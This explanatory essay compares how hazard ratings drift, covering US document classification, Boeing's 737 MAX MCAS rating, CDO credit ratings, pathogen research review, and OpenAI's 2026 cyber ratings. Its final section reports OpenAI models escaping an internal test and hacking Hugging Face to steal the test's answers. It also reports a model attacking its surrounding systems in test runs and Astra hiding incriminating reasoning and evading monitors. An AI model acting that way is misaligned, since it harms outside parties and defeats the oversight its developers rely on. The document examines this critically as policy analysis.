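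The 1953 Supreme Court case *United States v. Reynolds* shows how hard it can be to tell caution from concealment. In 1948 an Air Force B-29 testing secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia and killed nine people, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused because it said the plane's mission and equipment were secret, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. The decision became the foundation of the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence from a lawsuit.

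The Air Force later declassified the report, and an engineer's daughter obtained it in 2000. It described an engine fire and the Air Force's failure to install heat shields meant to prevent one, but contained very little about the secret equipment. The families thought this looked like a cover-up of negligence, and they sued again. In 2005 a federal appeals court rejected their claim of fraud because the Air Force could have been trying to protect details of how the B-29 itself worked. That is possible, but the report was also embarrassing, and no judge in 1953 had checked the Air Force's secrecy claim against the document.

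### The case for caution

A government can release a secret document later, but it can't take back one it has released. The official deciding may not know what an adversary has already learned, or which harmless-looking detail would let the adversary work out the rest. If a mistake could expose an informant, it may be reasonable to keep many harmless documents secret to avoid releasing a single harmful one.

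Governments also sometimes fail to protect information that should be secret. GAO considered the Energy Department's few unprotected secrets a greater concern than its excessive labels, because documents containing those secrets can end up in libraries or on public websites. Bruce and colleagues want less over-designation, but they also argue that the government protects its most important secrets too weakly.

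This is a good argument for starting with a high label when the facts are unclear. It is a much weaker argument for keeping the label for decades, or for applying it to a description of a wedding in Dagestan, as a US diplomat did in 2006. The higher level is also not always safer. The 9/11 Commission found that the CIA had not told the FBI that one future hijacker had entered the United States and another had obtained a visa. Labels were only part of that failure, since agencies also withheld information from people with clearances. Still, an official who considers only the danger of disclosure overlooks the danger of withholding information. Bruce and colleagues interviewed current and former officials and reviewed the literature, and found nobody, even among people who work in government security, who defended the present system as it stands.

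### What the reforms achieved

The most direct reform was a rule for doubtful cases. Under Obama's order, officials with significant doubt about the right level must choose the lower one, and if they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy, they must not classify the information. President Clinton's order of 1995 contained the rule about levels, President George W. Bush removed it in 2003, and Obama restored it.

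The rule that doubts should be resolved in favor of the lower classification level seems to have had little influence on habits. When the Defense Department's inspector general questioned derivative classifiers in 2013, more than 60 percent had seen similar information classified at different levels, and most of those people had used the higher level. They may have believed that the rule applied only to original decisions, since their own job was to carry over existing labels, but the rule was meant to resolve this kind of doubt.

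The government's statistics can't show whether the rule helped, because counting methods changed. Derivative decisions rose from 23 million in 2008, before Obama's order, to 95 million in 2012, then fell to around 50 million by 2015. Part of the increase came from a new counting method in 2009. Before that, the National Security Agency's reported total fell from 12.5 million decisions in 2002 to just seven in 2003 because it stopped counting emails.

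Formal challenges have corrected some labels but reach very few. People with authorised access brought 722 challenges in 2010, when officials made nearly 77 million classification decisions. Sixteen percent of the challenges changed the document's status at least in part. The 722 include objections that an unclassified document should have been classified. The oversight office found that many people didn't know they could challenge a label, and some agencies had no procedure for it. A challenger might also have to complain to the official who had made the decision. Goitein and Shapiro recommended allowing anonymous challenges and giving small cash awards for successful ones.

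Guides are a promising target because one correction can change thousands of derivative labels. Agencies must review each guide at least every five years. In 2006, GAO found that several parts of the Defense Department did not track whether their guides were current. The department's central library held an estimated 1,400 guides, while the organisations GAO visited reported having more than 2,200. DoD's *Interim FCGR Report to ISOO* (2011) recorded 70 percent of the guides outside the most restricted programmes as reviewed and declared accurate. But the officials responsible for the guides made those declarations themselves, and they could confirm that a guide was up to date without asking whether its contents still needed to be secret.

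Clinton's 1995 order was supposed to declassify most documents automatically after 25 years. Agencies insisted on checking them first, and in 1998, amid concern about the release of nuclear secrets, Congress required page-by-page review of many records. By 2011 the National Archives had a backlog of more than 400 million pages. Obama set a December 2013 deadline for clearing the backlog, but in autumn 2013 the Federation of American Scientists reported that the government would miss it.

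The audits required by the 2010 act led to modest improvements. Three years after its first report, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the department had fully carried out two of the 13 recommendations and partly carried out the other eleven, according to The Black Vault's post *Follow up to DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information*, which reproduces the findings.

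None of this changed what an individual official stood to lose. Goitein (2023), in *Statement of Elizabeth Goitein*, told a Senate committee that agencies still could not identify employees who overclassify, and that no president had taken significant action on classification since 2009. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the release of the remaining files on the assassinations of John F. Kennedy, Robert F. Kennedy and Martin Luther King Jr., but the order did not change the rules for classifying new records.

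### How excess labels weaken the necessary ones

Classifying too much can put real secrets at risk. If ordinary work involves classified documents, more people need clearances, and about 4.2 million Americans had one in 2019. People who handle pointless secrets every day may also stop taking the label seriously. Justice Potter Stewart wrote in the Pentagon Papers case that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified". The Coolidge Committee had already noticed a "casual attitude toward classified information" at the Defense Department in 1956, and it compared the rules to Prohibition, which Americans ignored because they thought it unreasonable.

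Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden, who were behind two of the largest leaks in US history, both said the government had wrongly kept the material from the public. Leakers have an obvious reason to say so, and nobody has measured how much overclassification contributes to leaks. But people who ran the system also worried that overclassification makes secrets harder to protect. A former head of the oversight office said that protecting secrets depends more on people than on markings, safes or alarms, and that it is hard to get people to follow the rules once they lose faith in the process.

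## When do companies and scientists rate their own hazards too low?

Officials who classify documents lose little by choosing too high a level, but an aircraft maker that gives a possible failure a high hazard rating has to do more analysis, may have to add equipment, and may end up with a plane that is harder to sell. The cost model predicts that designations will drift down when a high rating burdens the designator in this way. The Boeing 737 MAX, the credit ratings of complex securities before 2008, and US research on dangerous pathogens all fit this description, though the burden differs in each.

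### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157. On both flights, false readings from one sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

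Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines tended to pitch the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle (a high angle of attack). The software countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail.

Before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an airliner, the manufacturer identifies how each system could fail and rates each failure's effect as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A major failure may reduce the pilots' control of the plane or add to their workload, while a catastrophic one would probably kill several people and destroy the aircraft. The requirements for equipment, crew procedures and training depend on these ratings, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

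Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". The Indonesian accident report, quoted by the aviation site AirInsight, notes that this rating exempted Boeing from two detailed analyses required only for hazardous and catastrophic failures. One traces the consequences of each possible component failure, and the other works back from a bad outcome to its possible causes. The Indonesian investigators thought more rigorous analysis could have exposed significant problems with the design, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

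The rating also affected how many sensors MCAS needed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by its Democratic staff after an 18-month investigation, found that the rating was too low to require redundant features such as a second sensor. Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), a specialist blog post, says a hazardous rating would have required a dual-channel, fail-safe design, so that one bad input could not cause the failure alone. The MAX already carried two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. Boeing's earlier version of MCAS, for an Air Force tanker, used at least two and could move the stabiliser only once per activation.

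Boeing based the "major" rating on the assumption that pilots would notice the unwanted movement and correct it immediately with the normal controls. If the movement continued, Boeing assumed they would follow the standard procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the stabiliser's electric motor. In its guidance, the FAA let manufacturers assume a prompt and correct response, and presumed that pilots would deal with a runaway stabiliser within four seconds. An international panel of regulators later looked for studies to support the FAA's reaction times and found none.

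Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but the test was too easy. Engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would and watched what the pilots did, but they didn't simulate a failed sensor. On the real flights, the failed sensor also made the captain's control column shake and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB examined the two fatal flights and an earlier Lion Air flight that had the same fault and landed safely. None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed.

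Boeing already had evidence that some pilots would react too slowly to a runaway stabiliser. In a 2012 simulator session, one test pilot reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten and found the result catastrophic. An engineer then asked colleagues whether the hazardous rating was appropriate or should be raised to catastrophic because "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough". Six internal Boeing documents mentioned the ten-second result between 2015 and 2018. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that anyone had told the FAA.

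In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and allowed it to move the stabiliser up to 2.5 degrees, up from 0.6. Pilots reassessed the hazards in a simulator, and Boeing kept the same rating. That June, engineers discussed whether a faulty sensor could make MCAS activate repeatedly, and decided a redesign was unnecessary. Boeing later said its experts had judged that crews could manage the problem with well-understood techniques.

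Boeing had a commercial reason to make MCAS look unremarkable. A main goal of the MAX programme was to let pilots of the previous 737 switch to the new plane without simulator training. In June 2013, employees wrote that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. A Boeing employee authorised to do certification work for the FAA approved the plan.

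This is good evidence that Boeing staff wanted to avoid scrutiny, but weaker evidence about the hazard rating itself. The plan concerned how to describe MCAS, and the committee accepted that the description was technically accurate. The committee also wrote that it was difficult to know whether Boeing's failure to share the test data was deliberate deception or poor judgement. The chief project engineer told committee staff that when he approved MCAS, he didn't know that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a ten-second delay could be catastrophic.

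The FAA delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It had at first kept approval of the stabiliser safety analysis, which covered MCAS, but it handed that to Boeing too in December 2016, three months before certifying the plane.

According to AVweb's *Review Panel*, the international panel thought that delegation was not unsafe in itself if the regulator stayed involved, but that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. It also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's MCAS safety assessments until after the first crash,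 and that the process did not ensure that Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf were independent enough. A dangerously low rating could therefore be approved without anyone breaking the certification rules.

AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* reported that the international panel wanted manufacturers to remove hazards through design and rely less on pilots to correct them. The old assumption about how pilots would respond was also difficult to check. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA tests of pilots' reaction times during the MAX's recertification after the crashes.

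### Credit ratings

A credit rating grades the risk that a borrower won't repay, with AAA as the safest grade. If an agency rates a security as too risky, it may lose the customer.

Rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors, but around 1970 they began charging the companies that issued the securities. The usual explanation is that photocopiers let investors share ratings without paying for them, while issuers increasingly needed a rating to sell their bonds. Charging issuers meant that agencies got paid even when investors shared ratings, but it also gave them a reason to please the companies they were rating.

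The conflict was especially strong for collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO pools loans or bonds and sells claims on their income in layers called tranches. The riskiest tranche absorbs the first losses, so the others are safer. Issuers want the top-rated (AAA) tranche to be as large as possible because investors accept a lower return on it.

Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, describe the bargaining power that the issuer's bank had over rating agencies. The bank could use the agencies' software for free, so it often knew what rating a CDO design was likely to get before asking for one. If the bank and the agency couldn't agree on the assumptions, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency.

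A study of 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) issued between 1997 and 2007 used data from one of the three major credit rating agencies to compare the share of each CDO that was rated AAA with the share supported by the agency's model. The actual share was larger by 12.1 percentage points on average, and 84 percent of the adjustments were upward. Adjustments were largest for the CDOs with the lowest model results. In the lowest fifth, the model supported a AAA rating for 42.6 percent of the deal, but the agency gave that rating to 69.4 percent. In the top fifth, the average adjustment was about zero.

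Neither the CDO managers' experience nor protections such as insurance explained the agency's adjustments to its model's results, and the deals with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. An agency might have good reasons to depart from a crude model, but if the analysts had been using sound information that the model lacked, their changes should have made the ratings more accurate.

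The agency also failed to apply its own standard for the risk of default. Of the AAA-rated CDOs issued before April 2007, only 1.4 percent met the AAA standard, and most of the others met only the standard for AA, the next grade down. Griffin and Tang estimated that if the agency had followed both its model and its standards, the average AAA tranche would have been rated BBB, near the bottom of investment grade. They estimated the difference in value at about $86 billion across all 916 deals.

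Direct evidence of intent is scarcer. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, examined more than two million emails and found only a few embarrassing ones. In the best known, an analyst who thought the model missed half of a deal's risk wrote that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

Issuers could also shop for ratings by approaching several agencies and using only the most favourable ratings. Ichimura (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, summarises work by Benmelech and Dlugosz that found signs of this in CDOs backed by other securities. Tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, and their downgrades were more severe. By October 2008, Citigroup, AIG and Merrill Lynch had together written off more than $93 billion from their exposure to such CDOs.

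Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2012) argue in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* that an agency with stricter assumptions loosened its ratings to match a more lenient competitor. They found that tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one, which is hard to explain by shopping alone. If they are right, a second rating from an agency with the same incentive offers investors little protection.

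Reputation should discourage inflated ratings, because investors will eventually stop trusting an agency whose AAA bonds keep defaulting. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) tests this by studying the growth of Fitch in a corporate bond market that Moody's and S&P had dominated. As Fitch's share rose, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default. An earlier draft, *Reputation and competition*, attributes this to competition weakening the effect of reputation, which had partly sustained the quality of ratings.

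Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute this in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries whose ratings would have risen anyway. After accounting for such industry differences, they found no significant link between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings, which fits the view that agencies protect their reputations even when competition increases. Both papers give reputation a role but differ on how easily competition weakens it.

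Concern for their reputation probably restrained rating agencies less when they rated CDOs than when they rated corporate bonds. Investors have decades of records on corporate defaults, and bad corporate ratings come to light one company at a time. CDOs were newer, and most of their bad ratings came to light together, after the agencies had collected their fees.

### Dual-use biology

Scientists who label their own experiment dangerous can expect extra review, delay and perhaps the loss of a grant. US policy nevertheless relied on them to make the first assessment, partly because they know the most about what they plan to do.

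Under rules that took effect in September 2015, federally funded institutions had to watch for risky work with 15 listed pathogens and toxins. Scientists using any of these had to notify their institution's review committee and assess whether the work could have any of seven effects, such as making a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread. If the committee decided the project was "dual use research of concern", the institution had to tell the funding agency and write a plan to reduce the risk. The list was clear but narrow, and it included no coronaviruses.

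In December 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added a separate review for work involving "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". These are pathogens that someone has made more transmissible or virulent, and that could spread widely and cause serious disease in people. The agency considering the grant first decided which proposals to send for review. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for most such research, was supposed to refer any proposal "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use one of these pathogens.

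By January 2023, more than five years later, HHS had reviewed three projects. The GAO reported that month that HHS had no standard for interpreting "reasonably anticipated". Funding agencies could apply the phrase differently, so HHS could not be sure it was seeing every proposal it should. The GAO recommended that HHS develop a standard.

Three projects is strikingly few, but the count doesn't measure how many the agencies missed. Few laboratories do this kind of work, and some scientists may have changed or dropped their plans to avoid the review. To estimate how many projects were missed, independent experts would have to examine the proposals that funding agencies did not refer.

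In October 2022, a dispute at Boston University exposed another gap in the rules. Researchers at the university had put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto an early strain of the COVID-19 virus. The hybrid killed 80 percent of the infected mice, while Omicron itself killed none. But the early strain had killed all the mice it infected, so the university argued that the experiment had made the virus less dangerous. It also said it didn't need NIH's approval because it had paid for the work itself. An NIH official told the news site STAT that the agency would have wanted to discuss the work in advance. An honest scientist could choose either parent strain as the baseline, and that choice determines whether the experiment "enhanced" a virus.

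In May 2024, the White House science office combined the two systems into one policy, which covered more pathogens and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The new policy still relied on scientists to make the first assessment. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defined broadly, and called for penalties that could bar violators from federal life-science grants for up to five years. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement.

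In the meantime, institutions still had to identify their own hazardous projects. NIH told those it funds to report, by 30 June 2025, any projects that met the order's definition. In July, *Science* reported that NIH had suspended dozens of pathogen studies, including research on tuberculosis. The threat of a five-year ban could reverse the old incentive by giving scientists more reason to report doubtful projects, but it gives much less reason to those who expect that nobody will check.

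### Deliberate, honest or vague?

The evidence that raters deliberately understate risk is strongest for credit ratings. The agency usually replaced its own model's result with one the customer would prefer. If analysts had simply distrusted the model, they would probably have lowered its highest results as well as raised its lowest ones, but on average they left the highest results alone. Optimism about house prices may account for some of the inflated ratings, but it does not readily explain why the agency's AAA ratings seldom met its own standard until April 2007, when most new CDOs suddenly began to meet it.

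Boeing's hazard rating for MCAS began with an assumption that the FAA allowed and that Boeing used for all its aircraft. Its engineers may well have believed the assumption. The incentive to rate the hazard low probably mattered more later, when people inside the company asked whether pilots would react in time and whether MCAS should depend on one sensor. Boeing might have pursued those questions further if it had stood to gain from a higher rating.

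In biology, the vague definition is enough to explain many low labels. A scientist can sincerely decide that nobody would "reasonably anticipate" a dangerous result, and a reviewer would struggle to distinguish that scientist from a less scrupulous colleague who gives the same answer. Clearer wording would help with both, but the Boeing case shows that a designator can apply four well-defined categories and still get the level badly wrong.

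These cases can't show how often companies and scientists rate their own hazards too low. Congressional investigators obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records about the MAX because two of the planes had crashed. Most of the other failures Boeing rated as major may have been rated correctly, but correct ratings rarely lead to hearings. Hindsight also makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. In 2012, the ten-second test was one slow response alongside another that took about four seconds, though it now seems decisive.

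The CDO study is less vulnerable to this problem because it includes deals that held up as well as deals that failed. It covers only one agency, though, and the housing crash made many generous ratings look bad at the same time. Pathogen research offers no comparable test of its hazard labels. An experiment rated too low may never harm anyone, and if it causes an outbreak, investigators may be unable to trace the outbreak to the laboratory.

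## Did OpenAI's cyber ratings follow its own definitions?

Boeing and the credit-rating agencies had something to gain from low hazard ratings, and so does a lab that wants to release a model quickly. OpenAI's 2026 cybersecurity ratings can be checked fairly closely against its definitions, because the company published the definitions in April 2025 and later described much of its evidence. Twice it treated a model as being at the higher level before it was sure the model met the definition. Critics still accused it of breaking its own rules, mostly over how it handled models after giving them the higher rating.

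### A High rating on doubtful evidence

OpenAI explained in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that by December 2025 it was planning as though each new model could reach its High level for cybersecurity. Its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles with a hidden answer, had risen from 27 percent in August to 76 percent in November.

Under the Preparedness Framework, a model counts as High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do this by automating "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" or "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". The definition contains no numbers, so OpenAI had to decide which test results would qualify.

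OpenAI first applied the High level to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. According to the release's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and concluded that each took three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. It chose a benchmark and a pass mark for each skill. OpenAI considered passing all three necessary for High capability but not proof of it, because the tests were easier than attacks on well-defended networks.

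GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. In Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks, it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because its operations were not consistent enough, yet on CVE-Bench, the benchmark for consistency, the new model scored only three percentage points higher, at 90 percent compared with 87. It also solved none of the challenges in a harder set of multi-stage scenarios run by Irregular, an outside security lab.

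OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence of High capability. It assigned the level as a precaution because it could not rule the capability out. According to Fortune (2026), chief executive Sam Altman did not mention this uncertainty when he announced the model on X as the first that "hits 'high'".

OpenAI applied the label once it could no longer rule out that the model warranted it. We would expect a company that finds a label burdensome to demand strong evidence that the model warrants it instead.

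### The missing safeguard

OpenAI's framework requires several safeguards for models rated High in cybersecurity. These include protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning heavy use inside OpenAI. A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research.

Days after the release, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put this safeguard in place. Nolan (2026) reported the allegation and the company's denial in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI had already addressed the point in a note in the system card. It wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguard only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy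 is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough to complete something like a serious cyberattack. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

In the cybersecurity part of the framework, the words "in conjunction with" appear in the column that explains why the capability is dangerous. The column of required safeguards has no such condition. A separate entry on long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model is High in any category, which gives some support to OpenAI's claim that it meant the two to go together.

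The framework's appendix is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's reading. It lists five claims that a safety team can use to show that a model's misalignment safeguards are good enough, including "Lack of Autonomous Capability". Under that wording, OpenAI could have met the requirement by using tests of long-range autonomy to show that the model could not act on its own. Instead, it cited the model's supposed lack of autonomy as a reason the requirement did not apply.

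Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, adds that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion, though Gallagher writes for the Midas Project and is hardly neutral. AI Lab Watch is a better source because it commented on the framework when it was new and nobody was arguing about a particular model. It read cybersecurity as the only category that triggers these safeguards.

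Even if OpenAI's reading is right, its evidence about autonomy was weak. OpenAI conceded that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and had relied on proxies, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. A spokesperson said that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. The Midas Project replied that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's system card also reports that US government testers saw GPT-5.3-Codex still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. This does not prove long-range autonomy as OpenAI defines it, but it makes the capability hard to dismiss.

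OpenAI therefore used opposite burdens of proof for the same model. It could not tell whether the model had High cyber capability, so it assumed that it did. It could not properly measure the model's autonomy either, but assumed there was too little to matter. If OpenAI had asked whether it could rule autonomy out, the safeguard would probably have applied even on its own reading.

OpenAI did have some protection in place. For five months it had monitored its staff's use of its coding models, and it thought the results suggested a low tendency toward misalignment. But it reviewed the activity only after the fact, and it accepted that this would not be adequate for the formal report the framework requires.

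The framework's literal wording supports the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI may still be telling the truth about what it meant, since the framework mentions autonomy when explaining the risk. But OpenAI published its clarification together with the first model that benefited from it, which makes the clarification less convincing.

### Did the July breach meet the Critical definition?

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model escaped from an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the test's answers. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 as High.

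Several AI policy specialists thought the rating was too low. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a "plain reading" of the framework put the models at Critical (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the breach didn't reach Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold works. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the rating but promised a technical report.

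One of the two ways to reach Critical is to build, without human intervention, "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Johnston admitted that the phrase "all severity levels" left OpenAI room to disagree. Security flaws range from minor ones to those that give an attacker control of the core of a computer's operating system, and it was unclear whether the flaws the models had used were severe enough.

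A strict reading of "of all severity levels" requires a model to demonstrate exploits at every level. In practice this means the most severe ones, since a model that can build those can presumably build lesser ones too. A looser reading excludes only models that can exploit only minor flaws. The framework's description of the risk supports the strict reading, because it concerns a model that could find and use exploits "for all software". The definition also requires the exploited systems to be "many" and "critical", and OpenAI could reasonably argue that breaking out of one test environment and into one outside company did not meet that requirement.

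But the other way to reach Critical doesn't mention severity. A model qualifies if it can devise "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" and carry them out from start to finish, given only a general aim. The framework lists "novel zero-days" as an example of what makes an operation novel, and the models had used a previously unknown flaw. They also came up with their own plan to attack Hugging Face. It is unclear whether the targets were "hardened", a word the framework does not define, and whether one successful attack is enough to show a general ability.

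The breach is therefore strong evidence of Critical capability under the novel-attack part of the definition, and much weaker evidence under the exploit part. It does not prove that OpenAI's rating was wrong, but it does make the rating inconsistent with OpenAI's practice in February. OpenAI was then assigning the higher level whenever it couldn't rule it out, and it would have been very hard to rule out Critical for the unreleased model. In August, OpenAI repeated that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. It later called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, so it evidently never gave that level to the unreleased model. OpenAI did not explain why in its August and September posts about Astra.

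According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. This looks like an honest mistake, though it also saved the cost of monitoring. OpenAI's later tests suggested that the safeguards it used for customers would have prevented the breach, but the company had not applied them where the models were running.

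The breach also made February's dispute look less like a technicality, since the safeguard at issue was meant to protect against models running inside the company. Johnston pointed out that the models had operated independently for days, which made it hard to claim that they lacked long-range autonomy. Still, the safeguard might not have prevented the breach, because GPT-5.3-Codex was a different model and an isolated test may not count as "large-scale internal deployment".

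### The first Critical rating

OpenAI handled its next model, Astra, much more cautiously. On 7 August, after a few days of striking test results, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. It confirmed the designation on 1 September and released the model on 3 September.

The objection about severity no longer held, because Astra had gained full control of a hardened operating system. That is close to the deep access Johnston had suggested the definition might require.

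If OpenAI had wanted to avoid the label, it could still have insisted on "many" systems or on a complete absence of human help, because its main published examples involved one browser and one operating system, and human experts led those assessments. Instead it interpreted the definition loosely. In the opening of its September announcement, OpenAI summarised the threshold without the words "of all severity levels" and changed "without human intervention" to "without a person guiding each step", though the full definition appears further down the page.

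OpenAI would have needed a more demanding reading than this to keep the July model below Critical. Better evidence probably explains part of the difference, since OpenAI tested Astra specifically for these abilities. The breach had also drawn attention to OpenAI's ratings, and another underestimate would have embarrassed the company far more than an overly cautious rating.

### How much did OpenAI halt?

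For a model with Critical cyber capability, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2, from April 2025, describes controls for the High level in detail but has none for Critical. In that version, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It did not, and it rated Astra under version 2.

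OpenAI slowed its work considerably but did not stop. Some of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results.

| Work | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Runs in research clusters that could execute code or use internet-connected tools | Paused them immediately after the Hugging Face breach, then restored them case by case under new controls |
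| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, including some training of Astra | Paused it for two weeks after the breach |
| Internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | Began pausing it by 7 August; a significant number of workloads were still paused on 18 August |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Held it for longer than two weeks, then restarted it on 28 August |
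| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still held them back on 1 September |
| Other small-scale training and evaluation | Continued under stricter controls |

In its August account of the slowdown, OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research". But it paused work for two weeks in response to the breach, so the pause shouldn't count as compliance with the rule for Critical models. If the rule took effect on 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule out the Critical level, the company broke the rule as written by continuing some of its work on Astra.

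OpenAI has a reasonable defence. The halt applies to models that have reached Critical, and Astra's status was provisional until 1 September. The halt also ends once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and by 1 September it believed it had them. On this reading, the requirement to halt ended as soon as it took effect. OpenAI had restarted the largest training run four days before the designation that would have required it to stop the run.

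Any lab that chooses the date of a designation could use this defence, waiting until its safeguards are ready so that it never has to halt anything. OpenAI doesn't seem to have exploited this fully, because it published its provisional finding within a day and accepted stricter security and monitoring from then on. A company trying to avoid those measures would have had good reason to withhold the finding until September.

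Whether the safeguards were good enough is a separate question. OpenAI had no written standard for safeguards at the Critical level, so it set itself two aims: to prevent malicious users from getting Astra's most dangerous help, and to detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. It did not specify what result would meet either aim. Its evidence for the first aim included the much higher refusal rate on jailbreak tests, backed up by classifiers and limits on who could use the most advanced cyber functions.

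To test the model's own behaviour, OpenAI drew on the Hugging Face breach and gave models very hard hacking tasks, along with an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra triggered about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

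OpenAI also published results that weaken its case. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI's monitors check that reasoning for signs of trouble. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks successfully. OpenAI noted that its findings about evasion came largely from such adversarial tests, but monitoring was one of the main protections it relied on.

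OpenAI's leadership made the final judgement on the ratings. Under the framework, the chief executive or a delegate appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, can decide without the group's participation, and can accept any remaining risk. The board can reverse the decision. If OpenAI had published a Critical standard, outsiders could at least have compared the decision with it.

### The promised revision

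On 18 August, OpenAI said it would revise the framework to cover safeguards throughout training and deployment. A new version does not seem to have appeared, and none is among the posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out protections for each stage, from isolated environments during research to monitoring after release, but it is a separate explanation of OpenAI's methods. The wording that OpenAI called ambiguous in February therefore appears to remain in force ten months later.

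OpenAI's legal compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, repeats the Critical definition for cyberattacks nearly word for word as "Tier 3". Its section on safety measures does not instruct OpenAI to halt at that tier, and lets development continue if the company finds the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI designates this document as its framework under California's SB 53, so the promise to halt may be harder to enforce than the definition.

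### A high label with lighter duties

OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High on incomplete evidence and announced its doubts about Astra before it had to, which it would not have done if it were simply trying to keep its ratings low. The case of the unreleased model in the July breach fits that motive better, but Pachocki's admission suggests that the company misjudged the model's abilities, and nothing published shows that it knew the right level and avoided assigning it.

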